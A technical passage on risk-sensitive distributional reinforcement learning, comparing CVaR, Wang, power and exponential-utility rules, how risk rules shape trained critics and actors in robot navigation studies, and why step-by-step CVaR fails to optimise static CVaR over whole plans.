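The prospect-theory curve shows how the confusion can change an agent's behaviour. The curve is steep near 0 and 1, so when it is used as a sampling map, few of the mapped levels fall near the extremes. The weight on −10 falls to 0.135, and the risky action scores 15.9 instead of 12.4. Dabney and colleagues observe that the curve reduced the impact of the tails in their agent, whereas Rawat describes prospect theory as overweighting them. Each statement is correct for one use of the formula. So the agent with the human setting underweighted rare events, which people overweight.

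Formulas from finance and insurance can also cause a reversal, because they often describe losses, where high numbers are bad. Rawat's general formula for distortion measures uses this convention. Applied to returns with the CVaR function, it would average the best fraction α and score the risky action at 20, although the survey's own experiment correctly samples the lowest levels. A designer can catch all these errors by testing the finished rule on a gamble whose correct score is known or bounded. For example, any rule with a strictly concave weighting function must score the risky action below 14.

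### Which rules are coherent?

Researchers in finance call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions. For scores where higher is better, they amount to the following:

- An action that does at least as well in every circumstance scores at least as high. This is monotonicity.
- Adding a certain 5 to every return adds 5 to the score.
- Doubling every return doubles the score.
- Two gambles taken together score at least the sum of their separate scores, because one may pay off when the other fails. This is subadditivity, a name that comes from stating the condition for risks, where the combined risk must not exceed the sum.

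Every distortion risk measure is monotone, moves one for one with a guaranteed payment and scales with the stakes, so it is coherent if it is also subadditive. Wirch and Hardy (2006) proved in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance* that this holds exactly when the distortion function w is concave. CVaR and the cautious versions of Wang and power have concave distortion functions, so they are coherent. The prospect-theory curve is concave at low levels and convex at high ones, so its risk measure is not subadditive.

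Scoring an action by a single quantile of its return also fails. Han et al. describe value at risk, which scores a position by one quantile of its losses, as the leading measure of market risk since the early 1990s, and list its lack of subadditivity among its known deficiencies. In the running example, the risky action's quantile at level 0.25 is 20, which does not reflect the possible loss. The quantiles of two independent copies add up to 40, but the quantile of their combined return is 10, because at least one copy loses 36% of the time, so the rule penalises diversification. CVaR at the same level scores one copy at −4 and the pair at 5.2, so it rewards spreading the risk.

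Exponential utility is monotone, and adding a certain payment raises its certainty equivalent by the same amount, but it isn't coherent because it doesn't scale in proportion to the stakes. If every return in the example is doubled, a distortion rule doubles every score, so the choice stays the same. Exponential utility at λ = 0.1 now gives the risky action a certainty equivalent of −4.0 against a certain 8, so the agent refuses a gamble that it accepted at half the size. Utility functions and distortions can therefore lead to different choices when the stakes change, although Dabney and colleagues call them "fundamentally equivalent" approaches to risk. Exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral at small stakes, while a distortion rule is equally cautious at all stakes. This makes exponential utility suitable for an agent that takes many small gambles, but its λ depends on the units of reward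 and needs changing whenever they are rescaled.

A coherent rule can also ignore much of the return distribution. If the good 80% of the risky action's returns were half 0 and half 40, instead of always 20, the mean would still be 14, but the outcome would be much less certain. The action's score under CVaR at 0.2 would still be −10, while its score under power at −2 would fall from 5.4 to −2.3. Wirch and Hardy proved that a distortion measure always penalises such extra spread only if w is strictly concave, with no straight stretches. This condition holds for Wang and power but not for CVaR.

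This sensitivity to spread may matter more than subadditivity for an agent choosing between actions. A bank adds up the risks of separate positions, but a critic already predicts the total return from each action. Subadditivity would matter more if a designer trained separate critics for separate parts of the reward and added up their scores.

### Choosing a rule and its setting

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that if one action's return is at least as high as another's at every quantile level, every distortion rule scores it at least as high. The rules can disagree only when the quantiles cross, as they do for the safe and risky actions, where the risky action's return is lower at levels below 0.2 and higher above.

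An agent using CVaR at 0.2 refuses the gamble, while one using Wang at −0.75, power at −2 or exponential utility at 0.1 accepts it. Some of this difference arises because the settings have no common scale. An α of 0.2 is extreme in this example because the loss fills the entire worst fifth of the distribution, so the agent would still refuse if the gains were 20 million instead of 20.

A designer could remove that accident by choosing settings at which each rule scores the two actions equally, but the rules would still rank other gambles differently. Suppose a third action returns −100 with probability 0.01 and 20 otherwise, for a mean of 18.8.

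| Rule | Setting that makes risky worth 4 | Score of the third action |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α = 0.375 | 16.8 |
| Power | η = −2.42 | 16.0 |
| Wang | η = −0.925 | 10.3 |
| Exponential utility | λ = 0.103 | −55.3 |

The three distortion rules would choose the third action over a certain 4, while exponential utility would give up a lot of return to avoid it. CVaR multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α, which is 2.7 here, and the power rule by at most 1 − η, or 3.4. Wang's rule has no cap, and its multiplier for the worst outcome rises from 2.7 when the true probability is 0.2 to 8 when it is 0.01 and 15 when it is 0.001. None of these multipliers depends on the size of the loss, but under exponential utility that size dominates, since exp(−λz) is about 30,000 for a return of −100.

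The choice of family therefore depends on which risks matter most. If a large enough loss would be ruinous, exponential utility is more suitable than CVaR with a moderate α, but it depends heavily on the most extreme returns the critic predicts, which are often its least reliable outputs. Distortion rules are less sensitive to the critic's errors because they cannot magnify the largest one. If every predicted quantile is within 1 of its true value, the score is also within 1 of its true value.

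Coherence alone is not enough to choose a risk measure. *Upper bounds for concave distortion risk measures on moment space* (2017) notes that a risk measure suitable for one purpose may be inappropriate for another, and cites an earlier warning against the "blind use" of coherent ones. A practical approach is to write down several gambles, including at least one with a rare disaster, where the right choice is clear to the people who would bear the losses, and then look for a rule and setting that make the right choice in every case. The gambles should describe whole returns, because applying a rule separately at each step can produce a different degree of caution over the whole plan.

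Robotics researchers have mostly used CVaR and focused on how to set its level, α. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* that existing systems either fix α by hand or adjust it with a predefined rule, such as lowering it as the robot approaches an obstacle. Such a rule fails when the sensors can't detect the danger, as with a water current. Zhang and colleagues also object that CVaR ignores every quantile above its level. They give each of K fixed quantile levels its own weight, which allows any pattern of emphasis. When the robot is deployed, they score each action under the least favourable weights in a set of plausible ones.

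This removes the need to pick a single α, but someone still has to decide which weights are plausible. If the set contained every possible weighting, the least favourable one would put all the weight on the lowest quantile, and the robot would judge each action only by its worst predicted return. The size of the set therefore plays much the same role as α.

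## Do the learned weights stay free of the risk rule?

In the examples so far, the critic's forecasts stayed the same whichever risk rule the agent used, because the rule played no part in training. Many published systems use the same rule in training and deployment, so their forecasts depend on it.

### Where the greedy choice occurs

A greedy choice takes the action with the highest score. An agent such as IQN makes greedy choices in three places:

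- after deployment, whenever it acts;
- during training, when it acts to gather experience;
- inside the training target, where the algorithm picks the next action whose predicted returns it adds to the reward.

A designer can use a different rule in each place. A rule that operates only after deployment cannot affect the weights.

The rule used to gather experience affects the learned weights indirectly. An action earns the same rewards regardless of why the agent chose it, so with unlimited experience of every action the forecasts need not depend on this rule. In practice, the rule determines how much experience of each action the critic gets. Suppose an agent tries the risky action three times and loses once. The action's mean return so far is 10, so a risk-neutral agent keeps choosing it over the safe 4 and soon learns how often it fails. An agent using CVaR at 0.2 scores the action at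 −10 and avoids it except when exploring at random, so its forecast improves slowly. The neutral agent gets its better forecast by taking more losses during training, which matters little in a simulator but a lot on a real machine.

Seeking risk also skews the data the agent learns from. In *Pitfall of Optimism*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) built a chain of states with a reward of about 10 at one end and, at the other, a reward of about 5 or 13 with equal probability, which averages only 9. Some exploration methods favour actions with widely spread returns, on the assumption that the agent has more to learn about them. Cho and colleagues argue that these methods treat randomness in the reward as a lack of knowledge, and so keep steering the agent towards the random reward.

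### The rule inside the training target

The target policy, the rule that picks the next action in the training target, has a more direct effect because it determines which returns the critic learns to predict. If it picks the action with the highest mean, the critic predicts the returns of an agent that is risk-neutral from the next step on, whereas if it picks by CVaR, the critic predicts those of a cautious agent.

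Dabney and colleagues used the risk rule in their experiments with risk-sensitive IQN agents both to choose actions and in the training target. They still drew the quantile levels for the loss uniformly between 0 and 1, so the critic learned the good outcomes as well as the bad ones. But critics trained with different rules could give different forecasts for the same action, because their agents would behave differently afterwards.

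In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Théate and Ernst (2022) score each action by a weighted average of its mean return and a measure of its worst returns, such as CVaR. They change how an ordinary algorithm gathers experience and how it computes the training target, and write that this "has no consequence on the random return" the algorithm learns. This is correct in the sense that the target contains the next action's whole distribution without any reweighting. However, that next action is the one with the highest risk-sensitive score, so changing the score can change what the critic learns.

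### The cost of a clean separation

A designer can keep the risk rule out of the weights by training a risk-neutral policy and adding the rule at deployment, as Rawat did with the simulated shop. The disadvantage is that the critic then predicts returns for the neutral policy, which the deployed agent does not follow.

Suppose we add a step before the choice between safe and risky. The agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 3 or move on to that choice with no reward. The deployed rule is CVaR at α = 0.2, and there is no discounting.

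Neutral training computes the target as if the agent will take the risky action after moving on, because that action has the higher mean. The critic therefore learns that moving on returns −10 with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.8. The CVaR of that distribution is −10, so the agent takes the certain 3. If it had moved on, the same rule would have made it choose the safe action and collect a certain 4, so taking the 3 is a mistake under any attitude to risk.

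| Rule in the training target | Forecast for moving on | CVaR at 0.2 | First choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | −10 (20%) or 20 (80%) | −10 | Take 3 | 3 |
| Highest CVaR at 0.2 | 4 for certain | 4 | Move on | 4 |

A less cautious agent would avoid the mistake. When α is above 0.375, the agent would take the risky action, so the neutral forecast is correct. When α is between about 0.353 and 0.375, the forecast is wrong, but its CVaR still exceeds 3, so the agent moves on.

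The same mismatch can make an agent take too much risk. Suppose moving on leads to a return of 100 half the time and to the choice between safe and risky the other half, and the alternative is a certain 4.5. The neutral critic forecasts −10 with probability 0.1, 20 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.5. The worst fifth of those returns averages 5, which is more than 4.5, so the agent moves on. But if it reaches the second choice it takes safe, so the worst fifth of its actual returns averages 4, less than the alternative.

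Putting the rule in the target corrects these forecasts for one setting of the rule but makes them wrong for others. Suppose the certain payment at the start is 10 instead of 3, and a designer resets α from 0.2 to 1 after training. The critic still forecasts 4 for moving on, so the agent takes the 10, although moving on and then taking risky would return 14 on average. To make the agent fully risk-neutral, the designer would have to retrain the critic. Even a correct forecast does not guarantee a good plan. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* notes, citing Lim and Malik (2022), that applying a risk measure at every step does not necessarily maximise the risk measure of the whole return.

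### Training a separate actor

An agent that steers or controls motors has infinitely many possible actions and can't compute quantiles for each of them. Designers therefore often train a second network, the actor, to output an action directly, and use the critic to evaluate the actor's actions during training.

*DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains such an actor to produce actions that score well on a risk measure of the return distribution its critic predicts. The measure can be CVaR or another that the designer picks. The actor also gets a bonus for varied actions, which encourages exploration. The critic's training target uses the actor's next action, so the risk rule shapes the actor's weights directly and the critic's weights through the actor. After training, the agent acts without computing a risk measure, so deleting the rule from the program would not change its behaviour.

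Ma and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks where the agent must reach a goal past a zone that imposes random penalties. When the agent was a simple moving point, training with CVaR at 0.1 instead of neutrally raised the average of the worst tenth of returns from −13.6 to −10.8 and hardly changed the overall average. When it was a four-legged robot that also had to learn to walk, the same rule lowered the overall average from −442 to −920 and the average of the worst tenth, which it was meant to improve, from −813 to −1,623. Ma and colleagues explain that the rule gives too little weight to high returns, which discourages exploration. A milder rule, Wang's, improved both averages on the robot task, to −384 and −651. Strict caution during training can therefore prevent an agent from learning the skills it needs to be safe, which is a point in favour of training neutrally.

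### Giving the networks the risk level

An actor trained this way has one fixed degree of caution. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, make it adjustable by supplying the risk level as an input to both the actor and the critic. Their system, RC-DSAC, draws a level at random (between 0 and 1 for CVaR) at the start of each training episode and keeps it until the end. When the system reuses old experience, it can keep the level used to gather that experience or draw a new one.

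This solves the valuation problem in the example. When the input α is 0.2, the training target is computed for an actor that also acts with α = 0.2, so a well-trained critic forecasts a guaranteed 4 for moving on. When the input is 1, the same critic forecasts the gamble. The designer can change α without retraining, and the forecasts change accordingly.

Choi and colleagues trained a wheeled robot in simulation to pass through waypoints without hitting obstacles, then tested it for 500 episodes in 50 new environments. In one version its sensors covered only a narrow area ahead, and in the other they gave sparse readings in all directions. The table shows the results when the system drew new risk levels for old experience. SAC is a similar agent that predicts only average returns.

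| Agent | Collisions, narrow view | Reward, narrow view | Collisions, sparse readings | Reward, sparse readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

Lowering α mostly reduced the average number of collisions per episode, though in the narrow view it also reduced the reward. Choi and colleagues also trained a risk-neutral agent with an adjustable collision penalty. Doubling the penalty reduced average collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 with sparse readings, but only from 1.60 to 1.58 in the narrow view.

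The trained agents then drove a real robot over a 54-metre office course, once in each direction. SAC had five collisions in total, while RC-DSAC had none at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75. Two runs per setting are too few to measure a collision rate, but the robot remained controllable outside the simulator.

In RC-DSAC, however, caution depends on the learned weights. A setting of 0.25 makes the robot careful only because the actor learned to respond to it that way during training. Someone reading the setting can tell what the designer asked for, but must test the robot to find out whether the actor still responds as intended. When a program applies an explicit rule to a critic's forecasts, it computes the effect of α directly.

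Other robot controllers also apply the risk measure during training. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) convert a predicted distribution into a risk-sensitive value and use it to train the controller of a four-legged robot, with one parameter to adjust the controller's attitude to risk. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy for a moving robot that handles objects, which takes the risk level as an input. The critic predicts an undistorted distribution, but the algorithm applies the risk measure to it when updating the policy, so the policy that chooses the actions learns from distorted values.

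The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What picks the next action in the training target | Weights that depend on the rule | Changing the rule after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral training, rule added at deployment | The highest mean | None | Possible, but forecasts assume a neutral future |
| Rule in the target | The rule itself | Critic | Possible, but forecasts assume the old rule |
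| Separate actor trained against a distorted critic | The cautious actor | Actor and critic | Requires retraining |
| Risk level as an input | The actor at the same risk level | Actor and critic | Possible within the range used in training |

The learned weights stay free of the risk rule only if training is risk-neutral, the agent gathers its experience without the rule, and the rule is added at deployment.

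### Training with preferences that fade

Zhang and colleagues criticise this separation for a different reason. Some navigation systems train risk-neutrally and become cautious only at deployment, while others, such as RC-DSAC, draw one CVaR level for each training episode. In both cases, they argue, the agent gets little practice at making decisions while its caution changes, which it may have to do when it moves from open water into a crowded channel. They are concerned with the agent's experience, whereas the example above showed a problem with the forecasts, and a system can have both problems.

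Their method, preference-augmented IQN, exposes the agent to many attitudes to risk early in training and gradually makes it neutral. At each greedy choice, the algorithm draws random shares x₁ to x_K that add up to 1, one for each of K quantile levels. The draw usually gives most of the total to a few levels, which may be low, high or in between. The algorithm mixes these shares with equal weights:

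w_k = (1 − Δ)/K + Δ × x_k

The algorithm scores every action with the same weights and takes the action with the highest score. Δ sets the strength of the random preference and shrinks during training. In the boat experiments, Δ was 5,000/t^1.001 after t steps, so the random shares made up about 10% of the mixture after 50,000 steps and 1% after 500,000. For roughly the first 5,000 steps, Δ was above 1, and the algorithm exaggerated the random preference and replaced any negative weights with zero.

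The algorithm also draws fresh weights to pick the next action in the training target, but it puts that action's quantiles into the target unweighted. The agent starts by acting entirely at random, so many of its early choices to gather experience ignore the preferences. Some of the method's effect may therefore come through the target, where there are no such random actions.

The idea has precedents. Lyu and Amato (2020), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave cooperating agents an optimistic risk rule that became neutral as they stopped exploring. A closer precedent is Cho and colleagues' remedy for biased exploration, which they tested on 55 Atari games. It chooses the next action in the target using random quantile weights of nearly the same form, with the same fading schedule. They proved that its average forecasts converge to those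 of the best risk-neutral policy if the deviations from neutrality have a finite sum over training. Zhang and colleagues do not cite this work. Their main additions are the deployment rule and the application to navigation.

### How much error the preferences add

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the random preferences can push the critic's average forecasts from the best risk-neutral values. Let D be the width of the range of possible returns. When Δ is at most 1, the random preference changes an action's score by at most DΔ, because it moves only a share Δ of the weight and no two quantiles differ by more than D. In the worst case, an inferior action's score is too high by DΔ and the best action's score is too low by DΔ, so the target can pick an action whose mean is up to 2DΔ below the best. Discounting reduces the effect on the training target to 2γDΔ.

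If e is the largest error in the average forecasts before an update, the error afterwards is at most

γe + γD/K + 2γDΔ

The term γD/K arises because K quantiles only approximate a mean. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, D is 20. The preferences then add at most 3.6 to the error in an update when Δ = 0.1 and at most 0.36 when Δ = 0.01, and this contribution approaches zero as Δ does. The proof assumes that the critic stores every quantile function exactly and updates all states and actions together, but a neural network does neither.

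This result is evidence that the method does not fix the mismatch. The average forecasts end up close to those of neutral training, so in the earlier example the critic would again predict that moving on leads to a gamble. Although the agent has trained with other risk preferences, the target policy is almost neutral by the end of training, and the agent's caution again comes from a rule added at deployment.

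### The worst-case rule at deployment

After training, the agent stops drawing random preferences and scores each action using the least favourable weights permitted for its 64 quantiles. Weights are permitted if their KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) from equal weights is at most ρ. The least favourable weight on a quantile z is proportional to exp(−λz), the same factor that appears in exponential utility, but the algorithm finds a separate λ for each action so that the divergence equals ρ. If every return doubles, λ halves and the weights stay the same, so the rule does not become more cautious as the stakes rise. Zhang and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 12 milliseconds.

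The rule was milder in their tests than "worst case" suggests. For the boat, they set ρ to 0.005. In the running example, this would raise the weight on the −10 return from 0.2 to about 0.24 and give the risky action a score of about 12.8, well above the safe action's 4. The agent would refuse the gamble only if ρ were at least 0.27, more than 50 times the boat's value. If returns follow a bell curve, a ρ of 0.005 subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean, about as much as CVaR does at α = 0.95. For the drone, they set ρ to 0.0001, which subtracts just over a hundredth of a standard deviation.

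### Results for the boat and the drone

Zhang and colleagues first tested a simulated boat that had to avoid obstacles while unseen vortices pushed it around. The hardest version had 8 vortices and 10 obstacles, and they ran it on 150 layouts. The table shows how often the boat reached its goal with an ordinary, neutrally trained IQN critic and with a preference-augmented one.

| Rule at deployment | Ordinary IQN | Preference-augmented IQN |
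|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.25 | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| CVaR at 0.75 | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Mean | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| CVaR adjusted by distance to obstacles | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| CVaR adjusted by spread of low returns | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| Worst-case weighting | Not reported | 86.7% |

With the mean as the rule in both cases, the new training raised successes from 110 to 124. Replacing the mean with the worst-case rule added 6 more and reduced the collision rate, which includes leaving the permitted area, from 18.0% to 13.3%. Most of the improvement in success therefore came from training, and the gain from cautious deployment is small for 150 trials. Testing the worst-case rule on the ordinary critic would have shown whether the rule needs the new training.

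On the easiest course, the full method succeeded 97.3% of the time and collided 2.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% and 7.3% for ordinary IQN using the mean.

The second test used a simulated drone with four range sensors in a cluttered room. The ordinary IQN agent had trained with a different CVaR level in each episode. Its best success rate under any deployment rule was 70.2%, and its lowest collision rate was 6.0%. The full preference-augmented method succeeded in 84.3% of 300 environments but collided in 7.0%. The drone reached its goal more often mainly because fewer flights ended with neither success nor a collision. Using the mean instead of the worst-case rule gave almost the same figures, 84.0% and 7.5%, as expected when ρ is so small. A rule that lowered α near obstacles had the fewest collisions, 5.2%, but succeeded only 75.7% of the time.

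The best evidence for varied training comes from the boat results at moderate caution (α = 0.5), where it nearly doubled the success rate on the hardest course. The error bound does not explain this gain, because it covers only average forecasts, whereas CVaR depends on the lower quantiles. Perhaps more varied experience made those quantiles more accurate.

At α = 0.25, however, the new training made the results worse. On the easiest course, the boat's success rate was 8.7%, compared with 30.7% for ordinary IQN, and nearly all of its failures were collisions or departures from the permitted area. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding the upper three quarters of the distribution. The cause could also be inaccurate low quantiles, or a critic whose forecasts assume risk-neutral behaviour when the agent will actually be very cautious. The experiment does not distinguish between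 these explanations.

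## Does a cautious choice at every step add up to a cautious plan?

A user who asks for caution usually cares about how the whole task turns out, but a risk rule acts on one choice at a time. If the rule uses the mean, choosing step by step is consistent with judging the whole task, because the average of a total is the sum of the averages of its parts. CVaR does not add up this way, so an agent can guard against the worst fifth of outcomes at every step and still follow a plan whose worst fifth of outcomes is poor.

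### Two meanings of CVaR over many steps

Static CVaR applies the risk measure once, to the total return Z of a whole plan. Besides its definition as the average of the worst returns, it has a second formula, on which most of the methods below rely:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of [ s − E[(s − Z)⁺] / α ]

Here s is a threshold, E is the average, and (s − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return Z falls below s (or 0 if it doesn't). The maximum occurs when s is the quantile at level α. For the risky action of the running example, which returns −10 with probability 0.2 and 20 otherwise, the quantile at level 0.5 is 20. The average shortfall below 20 is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the formula gives 20 − 6/0.5 = 8, the same CVaR as before.

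Dynamic CVaR works backwards from the last step:

D(x, a) = CVaR_α[ R + γ D(X′, A′) ]

At each step it replaces everything that may follow with a single number, adds the immediate reward, and takes the CVaR of the result.

Static CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average total over the worst fifth of runs, which a user can check by running the agent many times. Dynamic CVaR has no such simple interpretation, because its caution compounds from step to step. For example, suppose an agent chooses ten times between the risky action and a certain 4, without discounting. If it always takes the risky action, the worst fifth of its runs average 3.8 losses and a total of about 86, compared with 40 for ten safe choices. Dynamic CVaR values the ten gambles at −100, the total if every one of them loses, which happens about once in ten million runs. An agent that applies CVaR at 0.2 to every choice, and uses the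 same rule in its training target, also turns down all ten.

Dynamic CVaR can also overstate a plan's value. Suppose a plan leads half the time to a certain return of 4 and half the time to a gamble that returns −10 with probability 0.1 and 20 otherwise. The gamble's CVaR at level 0.2 is 5, so the recursion takes the CVaR of two equally likely values, 4 and 5, and gives the plan a value of 4. But the worst fifth of all runs includes every −10 and averages only 0.5.

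### A rule that can miss both optima

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, studied agents that choose actions by CVaR at each step and use the same choice in the training target, as in Dabney and colleagues' risk-sensitive experiments. They proved that such an agent is not guaranteed to find the best plan under static or dynamic CVaR. It isn't computing dynamic CVaR because the target passes back the next action's whole distribution, and it isn't optimising static CVaR because each choice ignores what the agent has already earned.

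The proof uses a separate example for each optimum. Both have a probability of failure p = 0.3, α = 0.2 and a small certain payment ε = 0.05. In one, the agent chooses at the start between the certain 0.05 and a gamble that pays 1 unless two attempts in a row fail. The critic correctly forecasts that the gamble returns 0 with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 1 otherwise. Its CVaR is (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1) / 0.2 = 0.55, so the agent takes the gamble. Under dynamic CVaR, the second attempt is worth 0, because failure has probability 0.3 and so takes up the whole worst fifth of outcomes. The first attempt is then worth 0 for the same reason. The certain 0.05 is therefore the best plan under dynamic CVaR, but the agent doesn't choose it.

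Their third example shows the opposite failure, which matters more to a user who cares about whole runs. With probability 0.7, the first step gives a reward of 1 and the task ends. Otherwise the reward is 0, and the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.05 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7.

| Second choice | Total return of the whole plan | Static CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
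| Certain 0.05 | 0.05 (30%) or 1 (70%) | 0.05 |
| Gamble | 0 (9%) or 1 (91%) | 0.55 |

When the agent reaches the second choice, the gamble fails 30% of the time, so the worst fifth of its outcomes are all zero. Under the step-by-step rule, the agent therefore takes the certain 0.05, which gives the whole plan a CVaR of 0.05. Taking the gamble would have raised the plan's CVaR to 0.55. The best policy needs no memory, since it takes the same action whenever it reaches that state, but the step-by-step rule cannot produce it.

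The mistake is applying α = 0.2 again at the second choice. Only 30% of runs get that far, and the worst fifth of all runs can come entirely from them. That fifth would then be 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, of the runs that reach the second choice. At α = 2/3, the gamble's CVaR is 0.55, far more than the certain payment. By keeping α at 0.2, the agent judges the plan on only the worst fifth of the runs that reach the second choice, which are already unlucky.

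### Keeping a running threshold

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that an agent can optimise static CVaR by remembering one extra number. For any fixed threshold s, the best plan is the one with the smallest expected shortfall. A shortfall is an ordinary average, so standard methods can minimise it, provided the agent knows how much of the threshold remains. After a reward r, the remaining threshold becomes

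s′ = (s − r) / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the discount on later rewards. If an agent with γ = 0.9 needs a return of 10 and earns 1, it still needs 9 when discounted to the current step, which is equivalent to 10 at the next step.

In the third example, the right starting threshold is 1, the 0.2-quantile of the better plan. If the first step pays 0, the agent still needs 1 to reach the threshold. The certain payment would leave it 0.95 short, while the gamble would leave it 0.3 short on average, so it takes the gamble.

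Finding the starting threshold is a separate problem. Lim and Malik describe Bäuerle and Ott's procedure as alternating between finding the best plan for the current s and setting s to the α-quantile of that plan's return. In the third example, this can stop at the wrong plan. If s starts at 0.05, the certain payment has no shortfall, so it is the best choice, and the 0.2-quantile of the resulting plan's return is again 0.05. The procedure therefore stops at a plan with a CVaR of 0.05, although starting at s = 1 would have led to 0.55. A designer can avoid this by comparing plans across the whole range of starting thresholds.

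Thresholds also produce behaviour that a user might not expect from a cautious agent. Suppose an agent started with a threshold of 10, rewards are not discounted, and it now faces the choice between a certain 4 and the risky action. If it has already earned 6, it takes the safe action, which brings it exactly to the threshold. If it has earned nothing, the safe action leaves it 6 short and the risky one leaves it 4 short on average, so it takes the risk. If it has earned 20 or more, neither action can take it below the threshold, so the rule ranks them equally. Static CVaR can therefore make an agent bolder after bad luck and careless after good luck. This is the right way to raise the average of the worst runs, but a designer who wants an agent to be careful in every situation needs a different objective.

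### Choosing by shortfall with a distributional critic

Training an agent on every combination of state and threshold takes a lot of experience. Lim and Malik avoid this by reading the shortfall from a distributional critic that does not take the threshold as an input. Their agent runs an episode as follows:

1. In the starting state, take the action with the highest CVaR.
2. Set s to the α-quantile of that action's predicted return.
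3. After each reward r, replace s with (s − r)/γ.
4. In the new state, take the action with the smallest expected shortfall below s, and continue from step 3.

With N equally weighted quantiles, the shortfall is the average of (s − θᵢ)⁺ over the predicted returns θᵢ, so this rule takes hardly any more computation than CVaR. Lim and Malik also change the training target. Each stored transition includes the threshold at that step, and the target uses the next action that minimises the shortfall below the updated threshold. The rest of quantile regression is unchanged.

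They proved that the four steps carry out the best plan if three conditions hold. The critic must predict the returns of the best policy, that policy must be unique, and it must choose the same action in a state regardless of what the agent has earned so far. The last condition is restrictive, because static CVaR often calls for different actions at different thresholds. The returns that follow an action then also depend on the threshold, and a critic with one distribution per state and action cannot represent the difference. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the correct forecasts are also stable when the new training update is applied. Whether training reaches them from an arbitrary start remains open. The third example suggests a reason for concern. If the critic currently forecasts the returns of the plan with the certain payment, the threshold would be 0.05 and the agent would choose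 the certain payment again.

In the experiments, the method did better than the step-by-step rule. The simplest test had three successive choices between a bold action, with an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a mild one, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. One bold choice adds 0.2 to the average and 0.6 to the standard deviation. Three bold choices, with γ = 0.9, add 0.54 to the average and 0.94 to the standard deviation, which is more reward for each unit of added standard deviation because independent risks partly cancel. Lim and Malik found that the best fixed plan is bold for α above about 0.63, whereas the step-by-step rule makes a mild last choice whenever α is below about 0.83. Their agent achieved a higher CVaR than the step-by-step agent at every level they tested, from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

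They then trained agents to decide when to exercise a stock option within 100 days. They fitted a price simulator to ten large American companies' share prices from 2005 to 2015 and tested on prices from 2016 to 2019. The shortfall agent again did better across the range of α, especially at low α, where a risk-neutral agent did badly. The real-price test had only ten 100-day episodes per share, so the worst fifth for any one policy was two episodes. The 1,000 simulated episodes per policy are better evidence about the tail, though that evidence depends on real prices moving like the simulated ones.

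The Atari game Asterix gave the most striking result. Lim and Malik trained three agents of each kind for 30 million steps with α = 0.25, then ran each agent for 100 episodes. The shortfall agents had more concentrated returns and, overall, a better CVaR. The step-by-step agents did worse than the risk-neutral ones on both the mean and the CVaR, which they were supposed to improve. Lim and Malik acknowledge that longer training might change the order. Because γ = 0.99, the results mostly reflect the early part of the game.

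### Why tracking the risk level can fail

Another possible repair is for the agent to track the risk level instead of a threshold, updating it after each step as in the calculation that turned 0.2 into two thirds. Chow and colleagues proposed this in 2015, and many researchers adopted it, partly because a level always lies between 0 and 1, while a threshold can take any value.

The method uses the dual formula for CVaR, in which an imagined opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. A plan's score is the lowest average return the opponent can force. How the opponent divides the extra probability among the next states determines the CVaR level that applies in each. The recursion gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy that depends only on the state.

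*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage et al., 2023) showed that the recursion for CVaR can give the wrong value when the agent also has to find the best policy. In the paper's counterexample, the agent lands in one of two states with equal probability. The second state returns 10. In the first, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At α = 0.5, the plan with the gamble has a CVaR of −14 and the plan with the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

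The error comes from the order of moves. In the recursion, the action in the first state can depend on how much probability the opponent has put there. If the opponent puts all of it there, the level rises to 1 and the recursion selects the gamble, whose mean is 40. The opponent does best by putting 60% there, where both actions give an overall average of 4. A real agent has to settle on one action, and the opponent can then pick the division that is worst for that action. A finer grid of risk levels does not fix the error. Hau and colleagues note that methods based on accumulated rewards avoid it.

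*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* attributes the failure to conflicting requirements for the level. The worst half of the outcomes under the plan with the certain 0 all occur in the first state, so a correct evaluation needs a level of 1 there, but at that level the policy would take the gamble. With a third action added, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 require three different actions in the same state, all at a current level of 0.5. A single policy that depends only on the state and the current level cannot make all three choices. The paper therefore recommends that practitioners train a separate policy for each risk profile they need.

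### Learning for every threshold at once

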